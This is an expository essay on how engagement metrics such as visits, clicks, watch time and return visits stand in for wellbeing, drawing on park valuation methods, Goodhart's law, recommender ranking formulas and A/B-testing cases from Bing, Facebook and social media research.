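# Engagement metrics as stand-ins for wellbeing, and what is lost by maximising them

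## What engagement metrics count and what wellbeing means

An engagement metric is a count of use, such as visits, clicks, replies, minutes spent or return visits. Parks departments, social networks, search engines and chatbot makers keep such counts, and many judge their work by whether the counts go up. Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person, and no gate counter or server log records it. Anyone who judges a project by its engagement therefore infers how much good it does people from how much they use it, an inference that is sometimes sound and sometimes badly wrong.

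Suppose a city rebuilds a park and installs counters at the gates. The next summer the counters record a third more visits than before, and the parks department reports a success to the council. Suppose also that a social network puts a strip of short videos at the top of its home screen. Within a month most users have watched something in the strip, and the product team reports a success too. Nobody in either organisation has asked whether anyone's life is better. The reports may still be right, since people who walk to a park on a free afternoon usually have a reason for going. But some of the extra visitors may have switched from another park, and some of the viewers may have watched only because they had to scroll past the strip to reach their friends' messages.

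### What each metric records

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, define engagement as user behaviour that occurs during normal use of a platform and is "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. Several of them work at Meta, Google or Spotify, so the definition reflects how practitioners think. Platforms record this behaviour in a log, a file to which software adds a line whenever it detects a user doing something. Most engagement metrics are sums or ratios calculated from those lines.

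| Metric | Event behind it | What the event leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, sessions | A person passes a gate counter or opens an app | Why the person came |
| Clicks, plays | A user selects an item | Whether the item kept the promise of its title |
| Time spent, dwell time | Minutes pass between opening and leaving | Interest, slow reading, or a phone left on the table |
| Reactions, comments, replies | A user presses a button or writes something | Pleasure or anger |
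| Shares | A user passes an item on | Endorsement or mockery |
| Daily and monthly active users | An account appears in the log at least once in the day or month | What the person did there |
| Return visits | The same account appears again after an absence | Satisfaction, habit, or the lack of an alternative |

Product teams also count smaller events. Belitsky, a product manager, describes teams that track a new feature's clicks, mouse hovers and minutes on screen. Even a simple measure such as dwell time needs careful interpretation. Stray and colleagues point out that if older people read more slowly, a metric based on dwell time will overstate their satisfaction. Dwell time on the same article can also depend on whether it was the first one the reader clicked in a list.

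People rely on these records, despite how much they leave out, mostly for practical reasons. The software writes the log anyway, so adding another count takes almost no extra work, and the result is ready almost at once. Comparison is easy because a click is the same kind of event from year to year and city to city. The log also covers every user, whereas a platform surveys only a very small fraction of its users and has to pay for labels from human raters. Stray and colleagues estimate that behavioural records are more plentiful by many orders of magnitude.

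Engagement is also tied to revenue, especially in apps funded by advertising. Noom's *The mistake healthcare makes when measuring engagement* (2015) traces the counts of daily and monthly active users to these apps, which only need users to see the adverts and come back. Noom sells a health app and had an interest in drawing the contrast, but its point about advertising holds regardless. Engagement is less closely tied to revenue in other businesses. A subscription service, for example, needs to keep its customers for years, and Stray and colleagues say that current recommender designs struggle with long-term outcomes.

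A campaign's low cost can be misleading. Columbia Business School describes research on a health advertisement in India that encouraged people to protect themselves against malaria. Optimising delivery for engagement kept the campaign relatively cheap. Poorer and higher-risk people became much more likely to take precautions when they saw the advertisement, but the optimised campaign largely missed them. Making sure that a poorer or rural person saw it cost almost twice as much.

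### Three accounts of wellbeing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains the concept as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person". Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of something valuable only as a means to something else, and much the same is true of an hour on a website or a walk through a park gate. Clark's *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being* separates what wellbeing is from what causes it, much as asking what health is differs from asking whether smoking damages it. Studies of parks and platforms are nearly always about causes, but they first need some answer to what wellbeing is.

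Derek Parfit sorted the answers into three families in 1984, and most philosophers still use his scheme.

**Hedonism** holds that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Jeremy Bentham thought the value of an experience depended mainly on its duration and intensity. Minutes spent measure duration, but using them as a stand-in for wellbeing means treating every minute as equally intense and as pleasant rather than painful. John Stuart Mill added that some pleasures are better than others by their nature, which a count of minutes also leaves out.

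**Desire theories** hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Some versions count the desires people actually have, while others count only the desires they would want to have if they were fully rational and informed. Clark gives the example of an alcoholic who wants a drink but would want not to want it if she were thinking clearly. On the informed version, her life goes better without the drink.

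According to **objective list theories**, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Friendship and knowledge are often on the list. Clark names Aristotle and Martha Nussbaum as exemplars of this view.

Suppose a man opens a video app at nine in the evening, meaning to look for ten minutes, and puts the phone down at midnight. Most of the clips amuse him a little. He doesn't call his sister, as he had intended to, and in the morning he is tired and wishes he had gone to bed earlier. The app logs one three-hour session, about four hundred plays and a dozen likes.

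Theories of wellbeing differ over a man who spends three hours of an evening watching mildly amusing clips, though on reflection he wanted to stop, and is tired the next morning. A hedonist would weigh the amusement against the tiredness and might well find the balance positive, if smaller than a good phone call would have given. A desire theorist who counts actual desires could approve more warmly, since he wanted each new clip and got it. If only informed desires count, the verdict probably reverses, because on reflection he wanted to stop. An objective list theorist would find hardly any friendship or knowledge in the evening, but would credit him with some pleasure if the list includes it. If his sister had sent the clips and the two of them had traded jokes about each one, the hours and plays would be identical, but the list theorist would have a good deal to approve of.

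Criticising a metric doesn't require settling which theory is true. If the man had disliked the clips, kept wishing he could stop, and come away with nothing he valued, the evening would have been bad for him on all three accounts, and the log would still show three hours. The choice of theory matters when an evening is good on one account and bad on another, and such cases are probably common.

Clark criticises Parfit's scheme for omitting theories on which wellbeing is a person's own well-founded satisfaction with their life, and for using the objective list as a catch-all. Clark also distinguishes additive theories, which treat the value of a life as the sum of its good and bad parts, from compositional theories, which hold that the order and shape of the parts matter as well. A dashboard's total of minutes is additive by design. Ten evenings of scrolling while recovering from an illness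 may be harmless, but a compositional theorist would not estimate what ten years of scrolling do to a life by multiplying the effect of those evenings.

### What people choose and what they say

The usual way to infer benefit from use is revealed preference, which takes what people choose as evidence of what they want. If a family travels an hour to a park when it could have stayed at home, it presumably wanted to go. The inference is most reliable when people know their options, give something up to make their choice and are free to choose otherwise. Stray and colleagues write that it can fail because of cognitive biases, unequal information, coercion, and expectations that people have lowered to fit what is on offer. It is hard to apply to the man with the phone, because his swipes and his regret in the morning suggest opposite wants.

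Stated preference is what people say they want or value when asked. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube has asked users to rate past recommendations. Such answers can correct conclusions drawn from behaviour, but they vary with the wording and context of the question, and respondents tend to give answers that others would approve of. Stated preferences may also differ from what people want at a given moment. For example, a user who says he wants more documentaries may not want to watch one that evening.

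Both kinds of evidence are about what people want. A hedonist who relies on them must also assume that people want what will please them, and an objective list theorist must make the stronger assumption that people want what is good for them.

### From a logged event to a ranking formula

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of one that is hard to measure. A target is a measure that people or algorithms are set to increase. The same number can be both, and on a large platform a proxy typically becomes a target in a few steps.

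An engagement metric starts as entries in a log, which analysts add up and put on a dashboard for managers to watch. Chris Wiggins, the chief data scientist of *The New York Times*, writes in a column for Columbia's Data Science Institute that product managers then translate company goals such as revenue into product goals such as monthly active users, and those into indicators such as time spent or the chance of a click. The indicator becomes a target as soon as a team has the job of raising it.

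The team then changes the product and runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions and compares their behaviour. If the team chooses the version with the higher count, it is using the count as a target, even if nobody has announced a goal.

Finally, engineers may write the measure into the ranking algorithm, the software that decides which items a user sees and in what order. Stray and colleagues outline how a typical one works. Moderation removes forbidden items. A fast filter cuts what may be billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. The system gives each candidate a score, shows the highest, and often reshuffles them for variety. In simplified form the score is

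score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + s

where each p is the predicted probability of one kind of response (a reaction, a comment, a share), each w is the weight that engineers have given to that response, and s stands for signals that do not predict engagement, such as the credibility of the source.

The weights given to reactions and comments can change which post appears first. In an invented example, a holiday photograph has a 20% chance of a reaction and a 1% chance of a comment, while a post that starts a quarrel has a 5% chance of a reaction and a 4% chance of a comment. With weights of 1 for a reaction and 10 for a comment, the photograph scores 0.30 and the other post 0.45, so the post that starts a quarrel appears first. If the comment weight falls to 2, the scores become 0.22 and 0.13, and the photograph appears first.

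The best-documented example of the whole chain is Facebook's, from 2017 and 2018. Partnership on AI, which Facebook and Google help to fund, reconstructs it from public statements in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*. For years Facebook had surveyed a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen. Research at the time suggested that contact with people one cares about is good for wellbeing, and passive scrolling less so. Mark Zuckerberg then changed the product teams' goal from helping users find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions". This made the measure a target for people, and it became a target for software when engineers trained a model to predict such interactions and put the predictions into the formula for the News Feed.

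Facebook estimated that a related change to its video product cut time on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017. It published no account of how the changes affected wellbeing, which the new measure was supposed to stand for, so outsiders could see only the effect on engagement.

Between 2012 and 2016, YouTube pursued a blunter target of a billion hours of viewing a day. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, told the *Guardian* in 2018 that YouTube considered everything except watch time a distraction. That seems a little too strong, since Partnership on AI records that YouTube also suppressed clickbait and eventually added measures of user satisfaction. In a leaked 2016 memo, the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth went further than either target, writing that connecting more people more often was the one area in which "the metrics do tell the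 true story as far as we are concerned". Wiggins objects that a measure treated this way is no longer a proxy for anything.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. It came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they set targets for the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. Britain adopted this approach in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of the old relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

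At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart concluded that a regularity seen in past statistics will "tend to collapse" when the authorities try to use it as a means of control. McIntyre (2000), drawing on an encyclopaedia, writes that this happens in the monetary case partly because financial institutions can easily create new types of asset.

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives a more everyday example. Sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation depended on customs that held only while nobody tried to use it to control births.

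The familiar wording came two decades later. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later, in a published lecture on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

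Her sentence is broader than Goodhart's and more absolute, because he claimed only a tendency. In a first-person account that a blog reposted under the title *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his original remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He used "throwaway" again in a book interview that Radix UK's *Big data* quotes. He adds in the first-person account that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may adjust their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others to claim success. This applies to product teams as readily as to central banks.

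Neither wording of Goodhart's law specifies how quickly a measure becomes unreliable or how much pressure it can bear. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways a measure can fail, and describe a metric that can improve a system up to a point, after which pushing it further is useless or harmful. On that reading, a team that raises a park's visitor count, or a feature's, may do real good for some time before the count stops tracking the benefit.

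## How park visits are turned into estimates of benefit

A parks department that wants to know how much good a rebuilt park does usually starts by counting visits, with observers and machines, and then needs to estimate what a visit is worth. Economists have worked on that estimate since the 1940s. Their methods account for much that a count omits, including what visitors would have done without the park.

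### Counting the users

*Recommended Measures to Evaluate Park Use and Quality*, published by the National Recreation and Park Association, an American non-profit, calls direct observation the most objective way to measure use. It advises counting the people in a park two to four times a day on at least four days, including weekends, and repeating the counts in other seasons. The association's reasons for counting are partly political, since departments can use the figures to show the public and elected officials the value of an investment and to justify the next one.

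SOPARC, the System for Observing Play and Recreation in Communities, is a widely used protocol that dates from 2006. Observers first divide the park into target areas, such as a playground or a basketball court, that they can see across without obstruction. An observer then sweeps each area from left to right, counting the people in it by sex, age group and sometimes race, and noting whether they are sitting, walking or more vigorously active. This is too much to remember at once, so observers split it into four sweeps, as *Effectiveness of a free exercise program in a neighborhood park* explains. When researchers from North Carolina State University evaluated a Baltimore park in 2019, they scanned eight areas four times an hour, which meant filling in 32 forms.

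Each sweep records what people are doing at the moment the observer looks, so a basketball player who has been sprinting but is now standing under the hoop is recorded as sedentary. The number of people counted depends on how long they stay as well as how many come. If the sweeps find thirty people on average, thirty may be arriving each hour and staying for an hour, or 120 may be arriving each hour and staying for fifteen minutes. Observers who go home at dusk also miss anyone who visits in the evening.

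Gate and trail counters run continuously. Rubber tubes and magnetic loops register vehicles and bicycles, while infrared counters register anything that breaks a beam. They don't record how long a visitor stays or how many people are in a group, and they count a jogger who passes three times as three visitors. The association considers counters poorly suited to open parks with several entrances. Car counts must also be multiplied by an estimate of the number of people per car, and any error in that estimate carries through to the total.

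Phone location data avoids the problem of counting visitors at entrances. Companies buy location records, aggregate them and sell the results, which can show daily visits and movement within a large park. The records cover only visitors who carry a phone with location services on for at least one app, so small children are largely missing.

A parks department can learn why people visit only by asking them. Interviews in the park miss those who stay away. Household surveys can reach them, but response rates are often very low, and a mailing list drawn from the department's own programmes over-represents people already connected to it.

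### From trips to pounds

Economists normally estimate the value of a good from how demand changes with its price, but most parks are free. In a 1947 letter to the United States National Park Service, Harold Hotelling suggested treating the time and money visitors spend on getting to a park as the price of entry. Day and Smith (2017) write in *The ORVal Recreation Demand Model* that anyone who makes the trip presumably values it at no less than its cost.

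To apply the travel cost method to a single park, analysts group people by how far away they live, work out what a trip costs each group, and see how the number of trips per person falls as the cost rises. This gives them a demand curve, which they use to calculate consumer surplus, the most a person would pay for something minus what it costs them. A visitor who would have paid up to £7 to reach the park but spends £3 gets a surplus of £4. Economists normally mean this surplus when they say that a visit is worth £4 to someone.

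Economists can learn little from a study of one park about what its visitors would do without it, so they use a choice model, in which a person picks from a set of sites or stays at home. Day and Smith built one for ORVal, an online tool that estimates the recreational value of green spaces in England and, in its second version, Wales. They combined a national survey of adults' trips with a map of 129,575 sites. Suppose two parks both have two hectares of grass, and the more distant one also has two hectares of woodland. Someone who travels to the distant park must think the woodland is worth at least the extra cost of getting there. Day and Smith used the choices of tens of thousands of respondents to estimate how much each feature adds to a site's appeal and how much each pound of travel cost takes away.

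The surplus formula starts from an equation for one person and one site:

U = V + e

Here V is the site's appeal to that person after allowing for travel cost, and e is a random term for everything the analyst cannot observe. The person goes wherever U is highest. Under a standard assumption about the random terms, which gives the multinomial logit model, the expected surplus from having the whole set of sites to choose from is

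expected surplus = (1/b) ln(sum over sites of exp(V)) + a constant

where b is the weight on cost, the amount by which one extra pound lowers V. Dividing by b therefore turns units of appeal into pounds. The slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* give the formula in this form and restrict it to this one model. Nobody knows the constant, but it cancels when the analyst computes the surplus twice, with the park in the sum and without it, and takes the difference. That difference is the value of the park.

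The loss from closing a park depends on whether people have another one to visit. In an invented example, b is 0.25, staying at home has an appeal of 0, and two identical parks each have an appeal of 1. Having both parks rather than none is worth 4 × ln(1 + e + e), or about £7.45 a day, to one person (e is about 2.718). Having only one is worth 4 × ln(1 + e), or about £5.25. Closing one park therefore costs the person about £2.20 a day if the other stays open, and £5.25 if there is no other. Adding the losses from closing each park separately gives £4.40, far less than the £7.45 lost if both close. *Outdoor Recreation Valuation (ORVal) User Guide* (Day and Smith, 2018) describes the tool's regional totals as relatively conservative because each total adds up the losses from closing one site at a time.

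Day and Smith use a more elaborate version of the formula that treats sites with similar land cover as closer substitutes. If a wood closes, this version predicts that more of its visitors will go to other woods than the plain version predicts.

The estimates remain rough. Pebblebed Heaths' *Valuing Nature Report* (2018) applied several methods to one area of English heathland. A travel cost estimate, based on petrol costs and 422,495 visits, was £1.88 million a year. ORVal gave £1.72 million, but from 571,919 visits. The values per visit are about £4.45 and £3.01, so the totals are close only because ORVal's higher visit count offsets its lower value per visit. A World Health Organization tool, which covers only the health benefit to about 3,100 regular visitors, gave £446,310.

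### When more visits mean more benefit

Without any valuation at all, a rise in visits shows a rise in benefit if these conditions hold:

- Visitors know roughly what they will find and are free to stay away.
- Their alternatives are the same as before.
- People who already used the park lose nothing.
- The change has no effect on people who never visit.

Each newcomer has then chosen the park over something else, and nobody is worse off. The count still doesn't measure how much newcomers gain, because each adds one to the total whatever the benefit. Someone who nearly stayed at home gets a benefit worth only a few pence, while someone who had longed for a park nearby gains a great deal.

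The condition about information can fail because visitors have to travel to a place before they know whether they will like it. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, define the net benefit of an outing as the enjoyment minus the cost of travel, which nobody gets back if the place disappoints. Their example is someone who crosses town in heavy traffic to a restaurant that an influencer recommended, and leaves wishing they had gone to the café nearby. A first visit therefore shows only what someone expected of a place. Return visits are better evidence of benefit, since by then people know the place.

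Two more invented examples show what happens when the conditions about existing users and alternatives fail.

In an invented example, a quiet park has 1,000 visits a week, each worth £4 to the visitor. After the city rebuilds it for events, it has 1,800 visits a week, each worth £2.

| | Visits a week | Value of a visit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet park | 1,000 | £4 | £4,000 |
| Events park | 1,800 | £2 | £3,600 |

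Use rises by 80% while benefit falls by £400 a week. The earlier users must have lost at least that much between them, whether because of noise or crowding or because some of them have stopped coming. Their 1,000 visits were worth £4,000, and the newcomers, who come by choice, add to the total. Newcomers who cared less about the park than the regulars did would lower the average value of a visit, but they would not lower the total. A worse product can win an A/B test in much the same way.

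In this invented example, the first park is still quiet and has its 1,000 weekly visits. A second park across town, which had 500 visits a week worth £5 each to the visitor, closes. Of those 500 weekly visits, 400 move to the first park, where each is worth £3, and the people who would have made the other 100 stay at home.

Residents lose £2,500 a week at the second park and get back £1,200 at the first, so they are £1,300 a week worse off. The first park's count has risen by 40%, to 1,400. Its manager, who has changed nothing, could multiply the 400 extra visits by £3 and report a gain of £1,200. That figure would be correct if the extra visitors had previously had no park within reach, for instance if a new footbridge had connected their estate to the first park. The count would be 1,400 in either case, so to tell a gain from a loss the manager needs to know what would have happened without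 the change, which is called the counterfactual.

The choice model produces the same pattern. In the earlier example with two identical parks, a person visits each park on 42% of days while both are open, and visits the remaining park on 73% of days after the other closes. Visits to the remaining park rise by almost three-quarters, while the person loses £2.20 of benefit a day.

### High attendance in New York and London

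The High Line is a park on a disused elevated railway on Manhattan's West Side. Its co-founder Robert Hammond had expected perhaps 300,000 visitors a year, according to High Line Network's *The High Line's Next Balancing Act* (2017). It drew eight million in 2016. The Real Deal's *High Line co-founder thinks park failed Chelsea residents* (2017) gives a forecast of $1 billion in extra tax revenue over twenty years.

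Hammond told the magazine CityLab that the founders had wanted to create the High Line for the neighbourhood and that "ultimately, we failed". He wished they had asked the neighbours "What can we do for you?" instead of what the design should look like (DNAinfo, 2017). In an article in the park's own magazine, he regrets that the founders did too little to involve the 5,000 people living in public housing half a block away (Sherman, 2017, *Creating a More Equitable High Line*). A consultant who spent a year listening to those residents found that many didn't know the park was free and open to them. The Real Deal cites a City University of New York study that found visitors were "overwhelmingly white", although people of colour make up nearly a third of the neighbourhood's residents.

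Other critics were more concerned with harm to people who might never visit the park. A New York blogger who writes as Jeremiah Moss called it a "tourist-clogged catwalk" in a newspaper article that Archinect's *Disney World on the Hudson* quotes, and blamed it for some of the fastest gentrification in the city's history. One of the neighbourhood figures in Sherman's article says the park's economic success harmed long-term residents. Landlords raised rents, the small shops that public-housing tenants relied on closed, and much of the affordable housing in the area's rezoning plan was never built.

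Defenders replied that gentrification had begun before the park opened. Moss accepted this in Vanishing New York's *High Line Op-Ed Response* (2012), but argued that the park had given the process "a tremendous boost". The size of that boost depends on what West Chelsea would have become without the park, and neither side showed that. The rezoning makes it even harder to separate the park's effect from other causes.

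The neighbours also disagreed among themselves. A representative of a public-housing estate told Sherman that many residents saw little point in a park where they couldn't be active, but that a lot of them now attend its salsa evenings, which a resident had suggested. In a radio interview listed by WNYC, Hammond rejected the idea that the park was just for tourists. The eight million visits are strong evidence that visitors enjoy the High Line, but very weak evidence about the tenants nearby, for whom a rise in property values can be a cost even though park managers often present it to officials as a benefit.

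Festivals in Brockwell Park in south London might have left existing park users worse off, and the organisers surveyed residents about this. Brockwell Live's *Community Impact Report* (2025) counts more than 100,000 Londoners at that year's festivals, including 20,000 from Lambeth, the borough that contains the park. The festivals occupy less than a third of the site. In the survey, daily use of the park fell by 40% during the events, partly because people switched to occasional visits, and 17% of respondents avoided the park completely. Of those who regularly walked or exercised there, 43% found it harder to do so. Among residents, 41% reported no change in how they used the park.

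Festival-goers pay for tickets, so their attendance is good evidence that they expected to enjoy themselves. The survey is weaker evidence. The organisers have an interest in the results, and the 544 respondents probably do not represent the borough, since 61% of them had been to at least one festival, whereas 20,000 attendees would be well under a tenth of Lambeth's population. Residents with a grievance may also have been keener to reply, so it is hard to know which way the results are biased. Nobody estimated the value of the lost walks to compare it with that of the concerts, and the total benefit may still have risen.

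Lambeth Council's *Statement* also cited benefits that no visitor count includes. It put the events' contribution to the park and local projects at £150,000, and said they kept the Lambeth Country Show going, a free festival that drew 66,000 people in 2025. The council then cancelled the 2026 show because of the cost.

Residents went to court twice. In 2025 a judge ruled for Rebekah Shaman, a local campaigner who argued that the council lacked the correct planning permission, but the festivals went ahead. The council then granted permission for up to 32 days of use. In 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to that decision, holding that "recreation" includes music festivals, as Landmark Chambers' *High Court dismisses challenge to Brockwell Park festivals* reports. The court was not deciding whether residents are better off. After the ruling, a spokesperson for the organisers claimed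 in Shortlist's *London park festivals given lifeline as High Court strikes down complaint* that "the vast majority of the public" enjoy the events, although 35% of residents in the organisers' own survey had attended none of them.

### What a full valuation still omits

An economist could fairly reply that these are objections to raw visit numbers, not to valuation. A proper study compares the situation with and without the change, includes the other places people could go, and accounts for how a site's quality affects its appeal. When a park closes, a term drops out of the sum and the formula shows a loss, however busy the remaining parks become. When events drive out the quiet, V falls for the people who came for it. The ORVal tool also reports how many of a site's visits are made by people who would not otherwise have gone to any green space, and how many are drawn from other sites. A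 council that can afford such a study should trust it much more than a gate count.

The estimates then depend heavily on what the analysts include in V. Day and Smith describe a site by its type, size, land cover, official designations and features such as playgrounds. They leave out crowding and noise, so their model would miss most of what went wrong in the invented events park. They also constrained the estimates so that more natural land cover, or a special designation, could never make a site less valuable. That is a reasonable assumption about woodland, but it rules out the opposite result whatever the data. The LEEP Institute at the University of Exeter, which runs the tool, warns that the tool's figures are predictions and cannot reflect each park's unique characteristics.

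The model also assumes that the choices in the survey data are "somehow welfare-maximising", which the user guide calls its fundamental assumption. A trip that someone regretted is therefore counted as worth making. The survey covers only day trips by adult residents, so the estimates leave out children under 16, for whom cities build playgrounds, and tourists, who would account for a good part of the benefit of a place like the High Line.

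Any method based on trips has more difficulty accounting for people who do not visit at all. A woman who can no longer leave her flat may be glad that her grandchildren have somewhere to play. Other people care that a heath survives although they never intend to walk on it. Economists call this non-use value, and to estimate it they have to ask people what they would pay to keep the place, which brings in the difficulties of stated preference. Trip data also leave out harm to non-visitors, such as a shopkeeper who loses her lease or a family that cannot sleep through a festival.

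A well-off visitor will usually spend more to reach a park than a poor one who enjoys it equally, because the money matters less to her. A study that simply adds up willingness to pay will therefore value her visit more highly and tend to favour the parks that richer people like. Some critics object to pricing all such goods on a single scale, but even an economist who accepts the scale has to decide whether a pound should count the same for everyone.

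## How product experiments can record harm as improvement

A parks department can seldom rebuild a park for only half its visitors, so it has to estimate what would have happened without the change. A website can show two versions to different people at the same time, so its owners can estimate the effect of a change more reliably than they could with a choice model. But the experiment compares only what the owners chose to measure, so it may not show whether the people who got the new version are better off.

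### From random assignment to launch

An A/B test starts with a proposed change, such as a new ranking formula. Software assigns each user at random to the existing version (the control) or the changed one (the treatment), and shows that person the same version on every visit. A public holiday or a rival's launch affects the two groups alike, so if their behaviour differs by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference.

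Analysts then go through the numbers in a set order. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes teams at Microsoft that compute hundreds of metrics for a test and decide by a handful. The teams check data quality first. If software that should have split users evenly has put clearly more in one group, the result is unreliable. They next look at the overall evaluation criterion, the measure that decides which version wins. Guardrail metrics such as page loading time can still stop a launch if they get much worse, while diagnostic metrics such as clicks on a single button help explain why the criterion moved.

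Experimenters choose the criterion for success, and randomisation does not check whether they chose well. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of six designs for a "Find a home" box on a Microsoft property site. The site earned a fee when visitors clicked through to a partner, and the criterion was revenue per user. The winning design raised it by almost 10%, but that increase does not show whether more visitors found a home.

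The same change can count as a success by one measure and a failure by another. When Microsoft moved a block of links higher up the MSN home page, clicks on the block rose by 74%, but it was displayed three times as often, so its click rate (the share of displays that led to a click) fell by 40%. A team that judged the block by its click rate would have dropped the change, but Dmitriev and colleagues count it as a success because revenue rose while clicks on the page as a whole stayed level.

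*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a one-day workshop of 26 experts from platforms and universities, whose view was that managers make the final decision on a product change and may weigh things that no metric captures. But product teams are bad at guessing which ideas will work, so they run many tests. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 a year, and most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. That leaves little time to discuss each result, so the decision depends heavily on the criterion used to judge the tests. A team may also have a goal for the next six or twelve months. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) explains that analysts measure progress towards this goal by comparing users who get the new features with a holdback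 group who do not.

### The Bing bug

Executives at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had two main long-term goals: a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. During one test, a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%.

Kohavi and colleagues attribute both rises to the bad results. People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on adverts more because the adverts looked relevant by comparison. If Bing had judged tests by its goals, it would have had a reason to make its results worse on purpose. They compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers to competitors.

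To find a better criterion they broke the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The test design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number cannot show which version is better. In a better version, sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back with their next question. Queries per session should fall, because someone who finds the answer at once needs only one query. But people who give up also have short sessions, so fewer queries per session are good only if people complete their tasks. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks, but these are hard to identify in a log.

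An invented example shows how the parts can move in opposite directions.

| | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | 10 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Poor results | 9.5 | 2.4 | 22.8 |

Queries per user are 14% higher with the poor results, although people are already coming back less often. If a fifth of the users leave over the following year, the engine will get about 18 queries for every original user, fewer than it started with, but a month-long test would end long before that.

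Even sessions per user can mislead at first. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day test with 2.2 million users in early 2011, in which the treatment group was deliberately given worse search results from an older ranking algorithm. A search for "yahoo email", for example, returned Yahoo's home page first, followed by two largely irrelevant pages. On the first day, queries per session rose from 3.57 to 3.66 and the share of successful queries fell. Sessions per user, which the researchers had expected to drop, rose for three days before declining, and the fall became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. A team that looked only at sessions and stopped after three days would have preferred the worse algorithm.

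The effect was small. Users with the worse results searched on 4.500 days on average, compared with 4.515 in the control group, and they were no quicker to stop using the engine altogether. Many probably noticed little, since the top three results for most queries stayed the same.

Sessions per user is still an engagement metric. It suits a search engine fairly well, because people arrive with a task and can easily try a competitor. Return visits are weaker evidence that a product serves people well if it sends reminders or if all their friends use it.

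### Five routes from harm to higher use

The Bing bug raised use by making a task take more effort. A help page that doesn't answer the question gets more page views for the same reason. An improvement can also lower the count. In another MSN test, links opened in a new browser tab, so readers no longer had to reload the home page to return to it. Home page loads fell by 7.8%, which a team with a target for page views would have recorded as a loss.

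A product can also become harder to leave. If a subscription service hides its cancel button, some customers stay for another month and its retention figures improve. On a social network, the obstacle may be an endless feed or a video that plays automatically. These obstacles matter most when a person wants to stop but also wants to see the next clip.

Prompts such as notifications and badges bring people back to an app. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* says the system predicts how likely a user is to open the app after receiving a notification. The log records the visit whether the notification was about a friend's message or something trivial. One of the experts in Sigerson and colleagues described how a team could exploit this. Suppose that in past tests people who were active after seven days also tended to be active after sixty. If a team sends everyone a notification every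 seven days, more people will be active at day seven, but that figure will no longer predict activity at day sixty. The effect of a prompt can also last. Pinterest tested badges for more than a year, and the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5% but did not disappear. That is good evidence of a lasting habit, but little evidence of whether the extra visits were worth making.

Use also rises when the alternatives get worse, as it did for the park whose neighbour closed. An ordinary A/B test cannot detect this, because both groups have the same alternatives, but the company's total use goes up. Companies can sometimes make the alternatives worse themselves. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) points out that TikTok hides video comments from people without an account, and that X blocks them from seeing full threads. If a company tested such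 a restriction on visitors without accounts and counted new sign-ups, making things worse for non-members would look like an improvement to the platform.

Finally, people may join because others have joined. Someone whose classmates arrange everything on one app has a good reason to install it, even if she was happier when nobody had it.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2025) tested this last possibility with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money each student would need to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would later draw a sum at random and offer it only to students whose answers suggested they would accept, so a student who named too high a figure could miss an offer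 she would have liked.

They then varied what the other students would do. In one version, the researchers would ask all the other participants at the university to switch off too, and some presumably would. In another, all participants would switch off together. Current users' average answers were as follows.

| Situation for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving while others stay | would need $55 | would need $47 |
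| Leaving when some others leave too | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Students, including non-users, would pay $43 and $9 on average for everyone to leave. Someone who has never used the app but would pay to remove it from campus must be losing something from other people's use.

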